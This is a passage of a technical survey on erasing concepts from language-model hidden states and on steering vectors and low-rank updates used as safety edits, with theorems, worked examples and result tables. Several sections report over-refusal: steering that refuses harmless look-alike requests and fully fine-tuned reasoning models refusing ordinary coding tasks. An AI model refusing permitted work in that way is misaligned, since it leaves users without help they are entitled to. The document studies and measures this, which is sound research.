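*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a more general limit, which concerns all the information in a hidden state instead of one task. Let X be the original hidden state, C the concept and Z the edited state, which the edit computes from X alone. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, where a fair coin flip has one bit. The mutual information I(Z;X) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces that uncertainty. Erasure is perfect if I(Z;C) = 0. A standard identity says that

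I(Z;X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C) − I(Z;C|X)

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is also zero, because Z can depend on the concept only through X. That leaves

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|C) ≤ H(X|C)

where H(X|C) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept is known. The paper assumes that there are finitely many possible hidden states and that none occurs under two different values of the concept. The unavoidable loss is then H(C), which is one bit for a concept present half the time.

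One bit may be a tiny part of the information in a hidden state, but the bound does not determine which information is lost. Suppose each hidden state identifies only which of the four cells above a tweet belongs to, which amounts to 1.72 bits. Perfect erasure of dialect can keep at most 0.72 bits. One eraser that reaches this limit outputs "match" for happy tweets in dialect A and sad tweets in dialect B, and "mismatch" for the others. It hides dialect perfectly because it outputs "match" for 80% of tweets in each dialect. But it also outputs "match" for 80% of happy tweets and 80% of sad ones, so its output carries no information about sentiment.

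A second eraser uses a little randomness and three outputs:

- In dialect A, it labels every sad tweet "sad", a quarter of the happy ones "happy" and the rest "unclear".
- In dialect B, it labels every happy tweet "happy", a quarter of the sad ones "sad" and the rest "unclear".

Each dialect then produces 20% "happy", 20% "sad" and 60% "unclear". This eraser also keeps 0.72 bits, but a predictor that guesses on the unclear tweets reaches the 70% ceiling. Two erasers can therefore keep the same total information but damage a task by very different amounts.

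According to the paper, an eraser without randomness can reach the bound only if the concept's groups have the same list of probabilities, possibly in a different order. An eraser like the second one can reach it for any proportions by splitting its outputs at different points in each group. Both erasers treat the two dialects differently, which generally takes a nonlinear edit. A simple edit may therefore fall well short of the bound, and this shortfall is a loss due to the edit's form, in addition to the loss due to overlap.

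### Linear erasure and its guarantee

LEACE, the standard method of linear erasure, has a weaker goal. After the edit, no linear predictor of the concept can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss, a family that includes squared error and the usual loss for training classifiers. As He and colleagues explain, this holds exactly when the average hidden state is the same with and without the concept. Of all edits that multiply the hidden state by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE is the one that meets this condition with the smallest average squared change. For a yes-or-no concept and an invertible covariance matrix, its formula simplifies to

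x − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

where μ is the average hidden state, Σ is its covariance matrix, and c is the covariance between the hidden state and the concept. The vector c points from one group's average to the other's. The edit subtracts a multiple of c, so it is a rank-one change plus a constant. The guarantee is exact only on the data used to compute μ, Σ and c.

A nonlinear predictor may still find the concept. Suppose inputs with the concept are split evenly between −1 and 1 on some axis, and inputs without it sit at 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but the absolute value distinguishes them, and a language model's later layers could compute it.

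Like LEACE, SPLINCE removes the representations' covariance with the concept, but it also preserves their covariance with a chosen task label exactly. This is possible unless the two covariances point along the same line. For a yes-or-no concept, SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same single direction but map what remains onto different subspaces. An unregularized linear model makes the same predictions whether it is retrained on the output of SPLINCE or LEACE. SPLINCE can therefore help only if the model that uses the edited representations stays fixed, as a language model's later layers do, or is trained with a penalty on its weights.

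Linear erasure also causes collateral damage when the information to be removed overlaps with the information to be kept. Suppose a linear score separates collapsed from healthy lungs by the same distance d whether or not the patient has a tube. To give patients with and without tubes the same average score, erasure must lower the scores of those with tubes by βd relative to the others. In the X-ray data β is 0.77, so the score for a collapsed lung with a tube then averages only 0.23d above that for a healthy lung without one. Suppose also that the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the AUROC within each group is 0.90. The formula from He and colleagues then gives an AUROC of about 0.61 for those pairs, which make up 39% of all comparisons between a collapsed lung and a healthy one.

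### Leakage within a task class

The "match" eraser hides dialect only from someone who doesn't know the sentiment, because a happy tweet marked "match" must be in dialect A. He et al. prove that some leak of this kind is unavoidable when the concept and the task are associated. In that case, an edited state that is independent of the concept but still informative about the task must reveal something about the concept among inputs with the same task label.

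To see why, suppose a score revealed nothing about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Patients with tubes have collapsed lungs more often, so their average score would differ from that of the others by

β × (average score for collapsed lungs − average score for healthy lungs)

If the score is informative, this difference is nonzero, so the score is not independent of the tube. The linear version of the argument applies to both LEACE and SPLINCE, which preserves the linear task signal by design.

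An editor therefore has to choose which leak to prevent. TC-LEACE, a variant proposed by He and colleagues, makes the averages equal within each diagnosis and accepts whatever can be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis. It is still a linear edit and removes at most two directions. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear readers had lost under LEACE, while leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a margin the researchers had fixed in advance. The form of the edit hardly changed, so LEACE's goal had caused most of the lost accuracy. An editor who wants a model to keep discussing virology could similarly require that hidden states carry no information about weapons beyond what can be inferred from the topic of virology.

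The ordinary test for leakage can miss this problem. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the edited X-ray data was worse at guessing whether a tube was present than someone who knew only the diagnosis, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. In tests of 85 pairs of attributes on face images, leakage within classes persisted in all four image models.

### What nonlinear erasers achieve

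Nonlinear erasers are meant to hide the concept from every predictor, and their results show how far practice is from the limits above. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) present one such method, Obliviator, in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. In each round, it trains a small network to make the hidden state less dependent on the concept, as measured by HSIC, which can detect nonlinear relationships. It then rearranges the output so that useful information is easier to preserve in the next round. Testing after each round gives a curve of task accuracy against leakage. On three datasets with a fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, Obliviator reduced leakage to about chance, while the best earlier methods left it 12 to 14 percentage points above chance.

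Such results are reliable only if the tests are strong. When Akbari and colleagues tried a one-step version of their eraser, neural network probes did no better than chance at recovering the concept, but a support vector machine classifier still recovered it with about 80% accuracy.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, warn that a nonlinear erasure function may harm information unrelated to the concept. Their method, LEOPARD, uses a linear edit with a nonlinear training objective. It searches for a projection that makes the whole distribution of hidden states, not just its average, look the same in every group. The editor chooses how many dimensions the projection keeps.

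Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an encoder to turn the hidden state into an erased vector and a decoder to reconstruct the original from that vector and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the erased vector doesn't need to carry it, and an HSIC penalty discourages statistical dependence between the vector and the concept. The researchers prove that if reconstruction and independence are both perfect, the erased vector keeps all the information that the bound allows. They assume that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, which rules out any collateral damage from overlap between the two.

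All of these methods have been tried on Bias in Bios, a set of nearly 400,000 online biographies. The concept to remove is gender, and the task is to identify each person's profession from 28 options. The results below use BERT's hidden states. Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
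| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM (nonlinear) | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM (nonlinear) | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 of 768 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
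| Encoder and decoder, without profession labels | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

The two studies used different probes, so small differences between their results mean little. In the first, a linear projection kept 14 points more profession accuracy than KRaM at about the same gender accuracy, although by a second measure gender seemed somewhat easier to extract after the projection. In the second, two nonlinear erasers differed by 13 points or more. How researchers trained the eraser evidently mattered at least as much as whether it was linear.

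The linear edit did worse than the nonlinear ones on the DIAL dataset of tweets, where the concept to remove is race, inferred from dialect, and the task to preserve is sentiment classification. The nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, reduced race accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. LEOPARD, a linear projection, kept only 15 dimensions and still left race accuracy at 57.2%, with sentiment accuracy at 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain that a projection must delete a large subspace when the hidden state encodes the concept nonlinearly. The gap of a few points appears to be a real effect of the edit's functional form.

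All these accuracies come from new classifiers trained on the erased vectors. A safety edit has a harder job, because the model's own later layers must be able to use the result. Simai and colleagues tested this by steering Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, away from toxic text. They added to each hidden state the difference between the decoder's output for "non-toxic" and its output for "toxic", a change that varies with the input. They then compared methods at settings where the text stayed about equally on topic:

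| Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | Topic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Fixed steering vector, moderate | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| Nonlinear edit, moderate | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| Fixed steering vector, strong | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |
| Nonlinear edit, strong | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

At moderate strength, the nonlinear edit was slightly better on all three measures. At high strength, it removed more toxicity but produced slightly less fluent text. Most of the fluency loss occurred with both edits, so a richer functional form of this kind would not have prevented it.

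### Changing the overlap while keeping the method

Akbari and colleagues also varied how strongly race and sentiment were correlated in the tweets. They used hidden states from DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis, and ran Obliviator until the accuracy of predicting race fell to 55%.

| Happy tweets in African-American English / sad tweets in Standard American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
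|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% / 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% / 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% / 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The loss grew from less than one point to almost 15, as we would expect if removing race also removes the sentiment information that overlaps with it. The researchers attribute the loss to skewed sampling, which biases the estimate of how race and sentiment depend on each other in general. Both causes could contribute. The last row has the same proportions as the four-cell table, where the formula gives a ceiling of 75% for sentiment accuracy when race accuracy is 55%. But that ceiling assumes the hidden states reveal sentiment exactly, and sentiment accuracy here was 72.4% before the edit, so we can't use the ceiling to work out how much of the drop was avoidable.

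Simai and colleagues ran a cleaner version with artificial data. They built inputs from three independent numbers and made the concept depend on the first, with adjustable strength. Their eraser kept prediction of the concept at chance at every strength. The second and third numbers, which shared no information with the concept, remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the first became steadily harder to recover as its link to the concept grew.

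Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator reduced profession accuracy much less on hidden states from DeepSeek-LLM-7B than on those from BERT. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and is not necessarily inherent in the world. That is plausible for most of the loss they measured. But if profession and gender are associated in the test data, erasing gender perfectly still requires some minimum loss of profession accuracy, whichever model is used.

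### Limits on silencing and on matching

These bounds don't apply to silencing, because a model can keep information that it never outputs. Silencing has a different limit, because an edit that refuses some requests and answers others acts as a detector of harmful requests. Let D be the largest gap that any detector could achieve between the share of harmful requests it flags and the share of harmless requests it flags. An edit that refuses a share r of harmful requests must refuse at least r − D of the harmless ones. If D is 0.95 and the edit refuses 99% of harmful requests, it also refuses at least 4% of the harmless ones. The same limit applies to a gate, because it depends only on how similar the harmful and harmless requests are.

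That limit depends on how broadly the editor defines what to remove. Yoon and colleagues point out that "forget bomb-making" might mean blocking only step-by-step instructions or blocking much of the relevant chemistry as well. The broader target overlaps more with behavior the edit should preserve, so removing it causes more collateral damage under any form of edit.

When the goal is to match a retrained model, the edit must remove some ability, because the edited model must also lack any skill that the retrained one lacks. Suppose the original model scores 60% on a chemistry exam and the retrained one scores 52%. An edited model that scores 58% doesn't match the retrained one, however well it avoids the forbidden answers. An edited model that scores 45% has lost seven points more than the goal requires, and only those seven can count against the edit. Yoon and colleagues also define an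 approximate version of matching. If the two models' answer distributions differ by at most τ, their accuracies on the exam also differ by at most τ.

### Telling a limit of the goal from a limit of the form

An experimenter can test for damage from overlap by weakening the association between the two concepts in the data while keeping the edit the same. In the DeepMoji experiment, the loss was less than one point with balanced tweets, so the eraser's form and training could account for very little of the damage in that condition. If the loss had stayed near 15 points, the edit itself would have been the likelier cause. However, balanced data can't rule out every overlap, because a model may store two concepts in the same place even if they are unrelated in the test set.

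A second test is to relax the goal while keeping nearly the same form of edit. TC-LEACE did this and recovered most of the lost accuracy. When the goal is to match a model retrained without the target data, the retrained model shows the unavoidable loss directly. Few safety edits have such a reference, because a target like "hazardous knowledge" rarely corresponds to a definite set of training examples.

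To test whether an edit's form causes damage, only the form should change. One could train a linear and a nonlinear eraser on LEOPARD's distribution-matching objective and test both with the same probes. If the nonlinear eraser does less damage, the linear eraser's extra damage was avoidable, though it may have come from worse training rather than from its form. If the nonlinear eraser does no better, the objective itself may make the damage unavoidable, or training may have failed to find a better eraser. For example, Obliviator's curve on Bias in Bios could have been mistaken for the least damage possible when hiding gender, until another nonlinear eraser kept 13 points more at the same leakage.

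## Theorems on what steering vectors and low-rank updates can do

Overlap between the target and retained behavior sets a minimum for the damage from any edit. Several theorems bear on how close steering vectors and low-rank updates can get to that minimum, and the theorems' assumptions matter as much as their formulas.

### Linear gain and quadratic loss

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) compare how fast steering improves a target behavior with how fast it harms unrelated abilities. They add a vector of length r to the hidden state at several layers. They measure alignment by B, the probability of an acceptable answer minus the probability of an unacceptable one, which ranges from −1 to 1. They measure helpfulness by the probability of the correct answer to a question.

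In its last step, a language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and makes the token's probability proportional to e raised to that score. The alignment theorem assumes that steering moves the final hidden state by a distance λr. It also assumes that each unit of this movement raises the logit of every acceptable answer, relative to every unacceptable one, by at least Δ. The ratio of unacceptable to acceptable probability then shrinks by a factor of at least e^(Δλr), which gives

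B ≥ tanh(Δλr/2 + artanh B₀)

where B₀ is the value before steering. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve, nearly straight around zero and flat near −1 and 1, and artanh is its inverse. It appears because B equals (1 − x)/(1 + x), where x is the ratio of unacceptable to acceptable probability. (The published theorem has Δλr in place of Δλr/2, but the proof gives the half.) Alignment therefore grows roughly linearly at first, unless B₀ is close to −1, and then levels off.

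This result follows largely from the assumption that the vector raises every acceptable answer relative to every unacceptable one. Such a vector must succeed if it is applied strongly enough. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version that allows a few answers to violate this assumption, but its guarantee holds only up to a maximum strength.

The helpfulness theorem assumes that on questions unrelated to the target, steering changes the logits of the likely answers at random, with standard deviation σ per unit of movement. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, the chance P of a correct answer then satisfies

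P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · α(1 − ε) · (1 + (λσβr)²/2))

Here P₀ is the chance before steering, T is the number of likely answers, ε is the total probability of all other tokens, and α (at most ½) and β depend on the question. The proof uses the convexity of the exponential function. Raising a wrong answer's logit by 1 multiplies its weight by 2.72, and lowering it by 1 multiplies the weight by 0.37, so the average weight is 1.54 times the original. For small pushes, the linear terms cancel in this average and a quadratic term remains.

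Suppose a model refuses 25% of harmful requests, and each unit of steering strength adds 0.5 to the number inside the tanh. On each unrelated question, the model gives the correct answer 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. Each unit of strength raises the wrong answer's logit by 0.5 relative to the correct one on half of these questions and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half. Both values of 0.5 lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues report. The last column of the table is for a harmless question that resembles a harmful one. Its wrong answer is a refusal, so steering always raises that answer's relative logit.

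| Strength r | Harmful requests refused (at least) | Unrelated questions answered correctly | Similar harmless question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 89.8% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 48% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 | 71% | 86.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 95% | 76.7% | 54.9% |

Doubling the steering strength roughly quadruples the loss on unrelated questions but at first only doubles the gain in refusals. Weak steering therefore does little harm to unrelated abilities.

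The table uses exact averages, and the theorem's bound is looser. With P₀ = 0.9, α(1 − ε) = 0.45 and λσβ = 0.4, the bound starts at 95% and falls below 90% only once the steering strength reaches about 3.9. The theorem therefore limits how well a strongly steered model can perform, but it doesn't prove that weak steering causes harm.

### Questions close to the target

The random-noise assumption covers only questions unrelated to the steered behavior, and it probably fails for the retained behaviors most at risk. A vector that promotes refusal should also promote it on harmless questions that look harmful. Its effects on those questions then all point the same way instead of cancelling, so the loss from over-refusal is linear from the start, as in the last column, without an initial range where steering does little damage.

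Wolf and colleagues' experiments don't test this case. They steered Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B toward or away from racism and compliance with harmful instructions, and measured helpfulness mainly on exam questions in international law, medical genetics and computer science. On Llama 2, a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn B from negative to positive for every behavior. The probability of a correct exam answer peaked near zero steering and fell roughly as a parabola on either side, as did scores on coding problems.

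The curves match the theorems better in shape than in size. Fitting the alignment curves required a constant between 0.5 and 3, but measuring the logits directly gave 0.1 to 0.4. For helpfulness, the fitted values were 0.33 to 0.66 and the measured ones 0.1 to 0.4. In the test with harmful instructions, the model always chose its most likely next token, so its response to any one instruction flipped abruptly at some strength. The smooth curve came from averaging over instructions that flipped at different strengths, which the theorem doesn't predict.

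The helpfulness bound applies to any edit that moves the final hidden state in random directions on unrelated questions, including a low-rank update, because the proof doesn't require a fixed steering vector. An edit can avoid the bound by barely moving the hidden state on those questions, as a good gate would. Wolf and colleagues expect fine-tuning to preserve helpfulness better, because it takes many small steps and can train on several behaviors at once, but they don't test this. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses covariance-weighted steering, which chooses the vector to disturb typical hidden states less.

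### A quadratic loss without random noise

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive a quadratic loss from a different assumption. In their simplified model, each token belongs to one concept, and the trained network reproduces the next-token probabilities in its data exactly. The steering vector is the usual difference of averages, with the concept minus without it. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. Steering with strength α adds αM(z) to the token's logit, up to a constant shared by all tokens. The average prediction loss then rises by

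½ · Var(M) · α² + smaller terms

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no linear term because a perfectly trained network sits at the minimum of its loss, where a small step in any direction has no first-order effect.

This is consistent with the linear loss on questions close to the target because the two results measure different things. Prediction loss compares the steered model's probabilities with the original model's, including those for wrong answers. In the last column of the table above, increasing the strength from 0.5 to 1 roughly doubles the accuracy lost but quadruples the added prediction loss. At low strength, a general language-modeling score can therefore barely change while over-refusal is already growing.

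Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested real models on a million tokens of web text and found that prediction loss was U-shaped around zero steering, as predicted. The probability of the steered concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. They also prove that as the steering strength grows without limit, a transformer's output stops depending on the prompt, so every behavior the edit was meant to retain is lost. This happens because the normalization before the output leaves only the steering vector's direction.

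### Steering that imitates a weight change

The near-equivalence of hidden-state and weight edits that Adila and colleagues derive might suggest that a steering vector can do nearly everything fine-tuning can. Their result is narrower than that. The MLP in many current language models computes W_d m, with

m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and φ is a nonlinear function. The researchers compare a small change Δh to the MLP's input with small changes to its three matrices. Expanding both and dropping products of small changes gives these changes in output:

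steering: W_d [s ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

new weights: W_d [s ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)] + ΔW_d m

Here s = φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) in both lines. If W_gΔh = ΔW_g h and W_uΔh = ΔW_u h, the expressions differ only by the term ΔW_d m, which comes from changing the MLP's output matrix. Steering before the MLP has no counterpart to that term, but steering after the MLP can supply it because it adds to the output directly.

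The Δh that matches a weight update generally depends on the input. Take a single neuron that outputs 3·max(0, wh) with w = 1. At h = 2, raising w to 1.1 increases the output from 6 to 6.6, and so does adding 0.2 to h. At h = 4, raising w adds 1.2 to the output, but adding 0.2 to h adds only 0.6. Matching the new weight at both inputs requires adding 0.1h to h. The main method of Adila and colleagues accordingly adds W₂W₁h, a low-rank linear function of the hidden state. A fixed vector added after the MLP can only match a change in bias.

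They also find that it matters where in the layer they steer. In the model they measured, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% the size of the whole layer's output, so an adapter that reads only the MLP's output misses what attention and the residual stream contribute. They therefore steer at the end of each layer, after these contributions have been added together.

### Edits that only one of the two forms can make

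Adila and colleagues then prove that weight changes and input-dependent steering can express different functions. Consider a layer that outputs x + F(x), where F is a fixed nonlinear function. Retraining the weight on F gives x + aF(x), which leaves the x term unchanged. Linear steering of the layer's output gives b(x + F(x)), which rescales both terms by the same factor. Combining the two methods gives almost any combination c₁x + c₂F(x).

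Their example sets F(x) = max(0, x), so the unedited layer outputs −1 at x = −1 and 2 at x = 1. Three possible removal goals show the difference:

| Goal | Output wanted at −1 and 1 | Weight on F alone | Linear steering alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence positive inputs, keep negative ones | −1 and 0 | Yes, a = −1 | No | Yes |
| Silence every input | 0 and 0 | No | Yes, b = 0 | Yes |
| Halve negative inputs, keep positive ones | −0.5 and 2 | No | No | Yes |

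In the first row, steering can silence the target only by also silencing the retained inputs, so the edit's functional form causes the damage. But the proposition assumes F is fixed. Full fine-tuning can also change the weights inside F, and later layers can compensate for what one layer cannot do.

Adila and colleagues used each form to add abilities rather than remove them. They trained each one on six tasks in commonsense reasoning, mathematics and list processing, and compared its accuracy with that of full fine-tuning. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, and its column headings give the share of parameters trained.

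| Model | Fixed vector per layer (0.003%) | Rank-1 steering (0.005%) | Rank-8 steering (0.04%) | Rank-8 LoRA (0.41–0.45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | −0.9 | +0.8 |

Of these comparisons, the one between a fixed vector and rank-1 steering comes closest to testing the effect of form, because rank-1 steering depends on the input but trains less than twice as many parameters. Switching to rank-1 steering helped greatly on Gemma, somewhat on Qwen and not at all on the small Llama. On Llama-3.1-8B, it shrank the gap from 1.7 points to 0.9. Rank-8 steering did much better than the fixed vector, but it also trains more than ten times as many parameters.

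Adding a nonlinear function to the adapter made little difference. After instruction tuning, the nonlinear version won 11.3% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo and the linear version won 11.0%, with standard errors of about half a percentage point. This result is weak evidence against gates for safety edits, because these tasks don't penalize an edit for acting on inputs it should leave alone. The study also didn't examine side effects in depth.

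### How much rank is enough

The theorems of Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, give a rank at which LoRA can turn one network into another. They start with networks that have no nonlinearity. Such a network multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, and the aim is to make it behave like a single matrix W̄. Let

E = W̄ − W_L ⋯ W₁

be the mismatch before any update. The singular values of E are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, from largest to smallest, and its rank is the number of them that aren't zero. If each layer receives an update of rank R, the smallest achievable error is the singular value of E at position RL + 1. This holds as long as certain matrices are invertible, which is true of almost all random ones.

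This follows from expanding the product of the updated matrices, which differs from the original product by a sum of L terms, each with a factor of rank R. The total change therefore has rank at most RL. The best approximation of E with that rank reproduces its RL largest singular values and leaves an error equal to the next one. Zeng and Lee show how to choose the updates, layer by layer, to reach this approximation. If E has singular values 10, 5, 1 and 0.1 and the network has two layers, rank-1 updates leave an error of 1 and rank-2 updates leave none. Fixed vectors change only the biases in such a network, so they leave the full error of 10.

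For ReLU networks, the construction sets biases so high that most ReLUs never switch off. A group of M layers then acts like one layer of the target network. If both networks have random weights and width D, a rank of D/M is enough. For example, with eight layers per group, a 32-layer network of width 4,096 can imitate any four-layer network of that width using rank 512. But if the target is as deep as the original, M is 1 and the required rank is 4,096, which is no restriction. For transformers without skip connections (which real models use to add each layer's output to a running sum), the theorem gives a rank of half the width. At that rank, the two LoRA matrices together store as many numbers as the matrix they modify.

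For a safety edit, the network to imitate is an ideal edited model that lacks the target behavior and keeps everything else. The required rank is lower when the original model is already close to this ideal. If the two differ by a rank-4 change in each layer, rank-4 updates can reproduce the ideal model exactly. The theorems don't establish whether real safety targets have such an ideal model, which is an empirical question. The ranks they give for nonlinear networks are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work. In Zeng and Lee's small ReLU networks, ordinary training at low rank outperformed their construction.

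Where an update is applied can matter more than how many parameters it trains. Zeng and Lee prove that if the first layer of a random ReLU network stays frozen, no change to the later layers can make the network match even a one-layer target. Low-rank updates to all the layers can make it match, and in a deep network they train far fewer parameters.

### Why training may miss a solution that exists

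Zeng and Lee leave out optimization and generalization, and both matter for a safety edit. Their construction uses the weights of the target network, but a developer doesn't have the ideal edited model and can only train on examples. Suppose two updates of the same rank both refuse every weapons request in the training data, but one of them also refuses chemistry homework. If the data contain no chemistry homework, both updates have the same training loss. If training produces the more harmful one, the extra damage comes from how the update was found, because another update of the same rank avoids it.

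Training can also leave part of a more expressive form unused. Adila and colleagues trained weight updates and steering together, a combination they prove is more expressive than either alone. Early in training, each learns the directions that reduce the error fastest. In a Llama model these directions nearly coincided, so the two parts made much the same change. On grade-school mathematics with Gemma-3-1B, LoRA alone scored 22.6%, steering alone 21.6% and the combination 22.8%. Forcing the two parts to write in perpendicular directions raised the combination's score to 24.4%. Someone who saw only the first three scores could have concluded that the more expressive form was useless.

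### How far the linear picture reaches

The equivalence between steering and weight changes holds only for small changes. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, an essay from 2026, gives a formula for how small. Suppose that adding α times a direction changes the model's loss by

gα + ½cα² + ⅙tα³

where g is the slope along the direction, c the curvature and t the third derivative. The effect counts as linear while the sizes of the last two terms add up to no more than a chosen fraction τ of the first. Solving for the largest such α gives

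α* = (−3|c| + √(9c² + 24τ|t||g|)) / (2|t|)

With g = 1, c = 4, t = 6 and τ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.22.

The essay tests this formula on eight language models, using 120 inputs per model and seven methods for finding directions. The correlation between predicted and measured radii ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 across models. At α = 1, a common choice, linearity failed on 92% of inputs for the median combination of model, layer and method.

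An edit can have a small radius without being destructive. If the slope g is close to zero, even harmless curvature soon exceeds it, and the radius shrinks toward zero. In a perfectly trained network, the average prediction loss has no slope, so no edit, however gentle, has a linear effect on that loss.

The essay's unlearning test confirms that the radius is a poor guide to damage. The task was to remove dangerous knowledge by pushing along ten directions while keeping general ability above a set floor. A standard fixed strength, 3 to 54 times the radius, succeeded. Strengths set by the radius removed less of the knowledge and still pushed general ability below the floor. In a separate test on steering personality traits, one AI judge preferred the radius-based strengths to the strongest fixed setting on 37 of 45 prompts, but another preferred them on only 21.

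*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) limits steering by a different kind of radius, the distance from the current hidden state to the average for accepted requests or the average for refused ones, whichever is nearer. This limit is meant to keep the edited state in a region that the training data cover, but the effect of steering may still be nonlinear there.

How the model reacts outside the linear range depends heavily on the direction of the change. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, estimated the curvature of the loss along many directions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The most curved direction was 50 to 3,727 times as curved as the least curved one they found. Only 1% to 5% of a typical steering vector's squared length lay along the 15 most curved directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, deleting that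 part reduced the vector's effect on next-token probabilities by a factor of three to four.

Deleting the most curved part of a steering vector also improved its intended effect. A vector meant to strengthen refusal in Qwen2.5-7B instead lowered the share of harmful requests refused from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. With its most curved part deleted, the vector raised the share to between 88% and 98%. Both edits are fixed vectors of nearly the same length and direction, so the original failed because of how it was found, not because of a limit on what fixed vectors can do.

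*Curveball Steering* (2026) attributes some steering failures to the linear form of the edit. It reports that hidden states lie along curved surfaces whose shape depends on the concept, and that steering along a curve often works better than steering in a straight line, especially where the curvature is strong. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters.

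## Experiments comparing low-rank updates with full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can make any weight change that a low-rank update can, so the best full update must be at least as good as the best low-rank one. But training rarely finds the best update of either kind, and the results of two studies seem to conflict. In one, rank-one updates taught models to refuse harmful requests with much less collateral damage than full fine-tuning caused. In the other, low-rank updates barely changed a planted behavior, while full fine-tuning often weakened it.

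### Teaching reasoning models to refuse

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Training them to do this often weakens their refusals, so developers add safety training afterwards. The safety training tends to lower the models' scores in mathematics, science and coding, a loss known as the safety tax.

To see whether the tax depends on the form of the update, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three open reasoning models, two with the Qwen architecture (7B and 14B parameters) and one with Llama (8B). The training data paired harmful requests with a one-line thought and a refusal. They ran full fine-tuning for five passes through the data and LoRA for ten, and tested each model after every pass. By default, LoRA had rank 1 and changed only the MLP layers.

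They measured safety on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, with another model judging whether each response was safe. They measured reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and two coding benchmarks (HumanEval and MBPP).

LoRA made all three models about as safe as full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning lowered reasoning accuracy, while LoRA kept it close to the original level. With LoRA, the 14B model did slightly worse on coding and the 8B model did slightly worse on AIME, while the 7B model improved slightly across the tasks.

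Some of the safety tax in this experiment was over-refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned model often refused ordinary coding tasks. The standard coding test hides these refusals by starting the model's answer with a sentence announcing a Python script, which pushes the model to write code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence. A model that refuses a programming exercise may still be able to solve it, so the accuracy loss overstates how much ability the edit destroyed.

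The training data made over-refusal likely because every example ended in a refusal, so a model that refused everything would fit the data perfectly. LoRA led to less over-refusal on the same data, but adding harmless requests with normal answers might have reduced over-refusal in full fine-tuning just as much. Full fine-tuning can produce any update that LoRA can, so its extra damage must come from which update the training finds.

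### Rank, layers and modules

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that full fine-tuning changes many more directions than refusal needs, so they computed the stable rank of its weight changes in the 14B model. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values of 3, 2 and 1, for example, give a stable rank of 14/9, or about 1.6, because most of the change lies along one direction. In most layers, the stable rank was between about 40 and 100.

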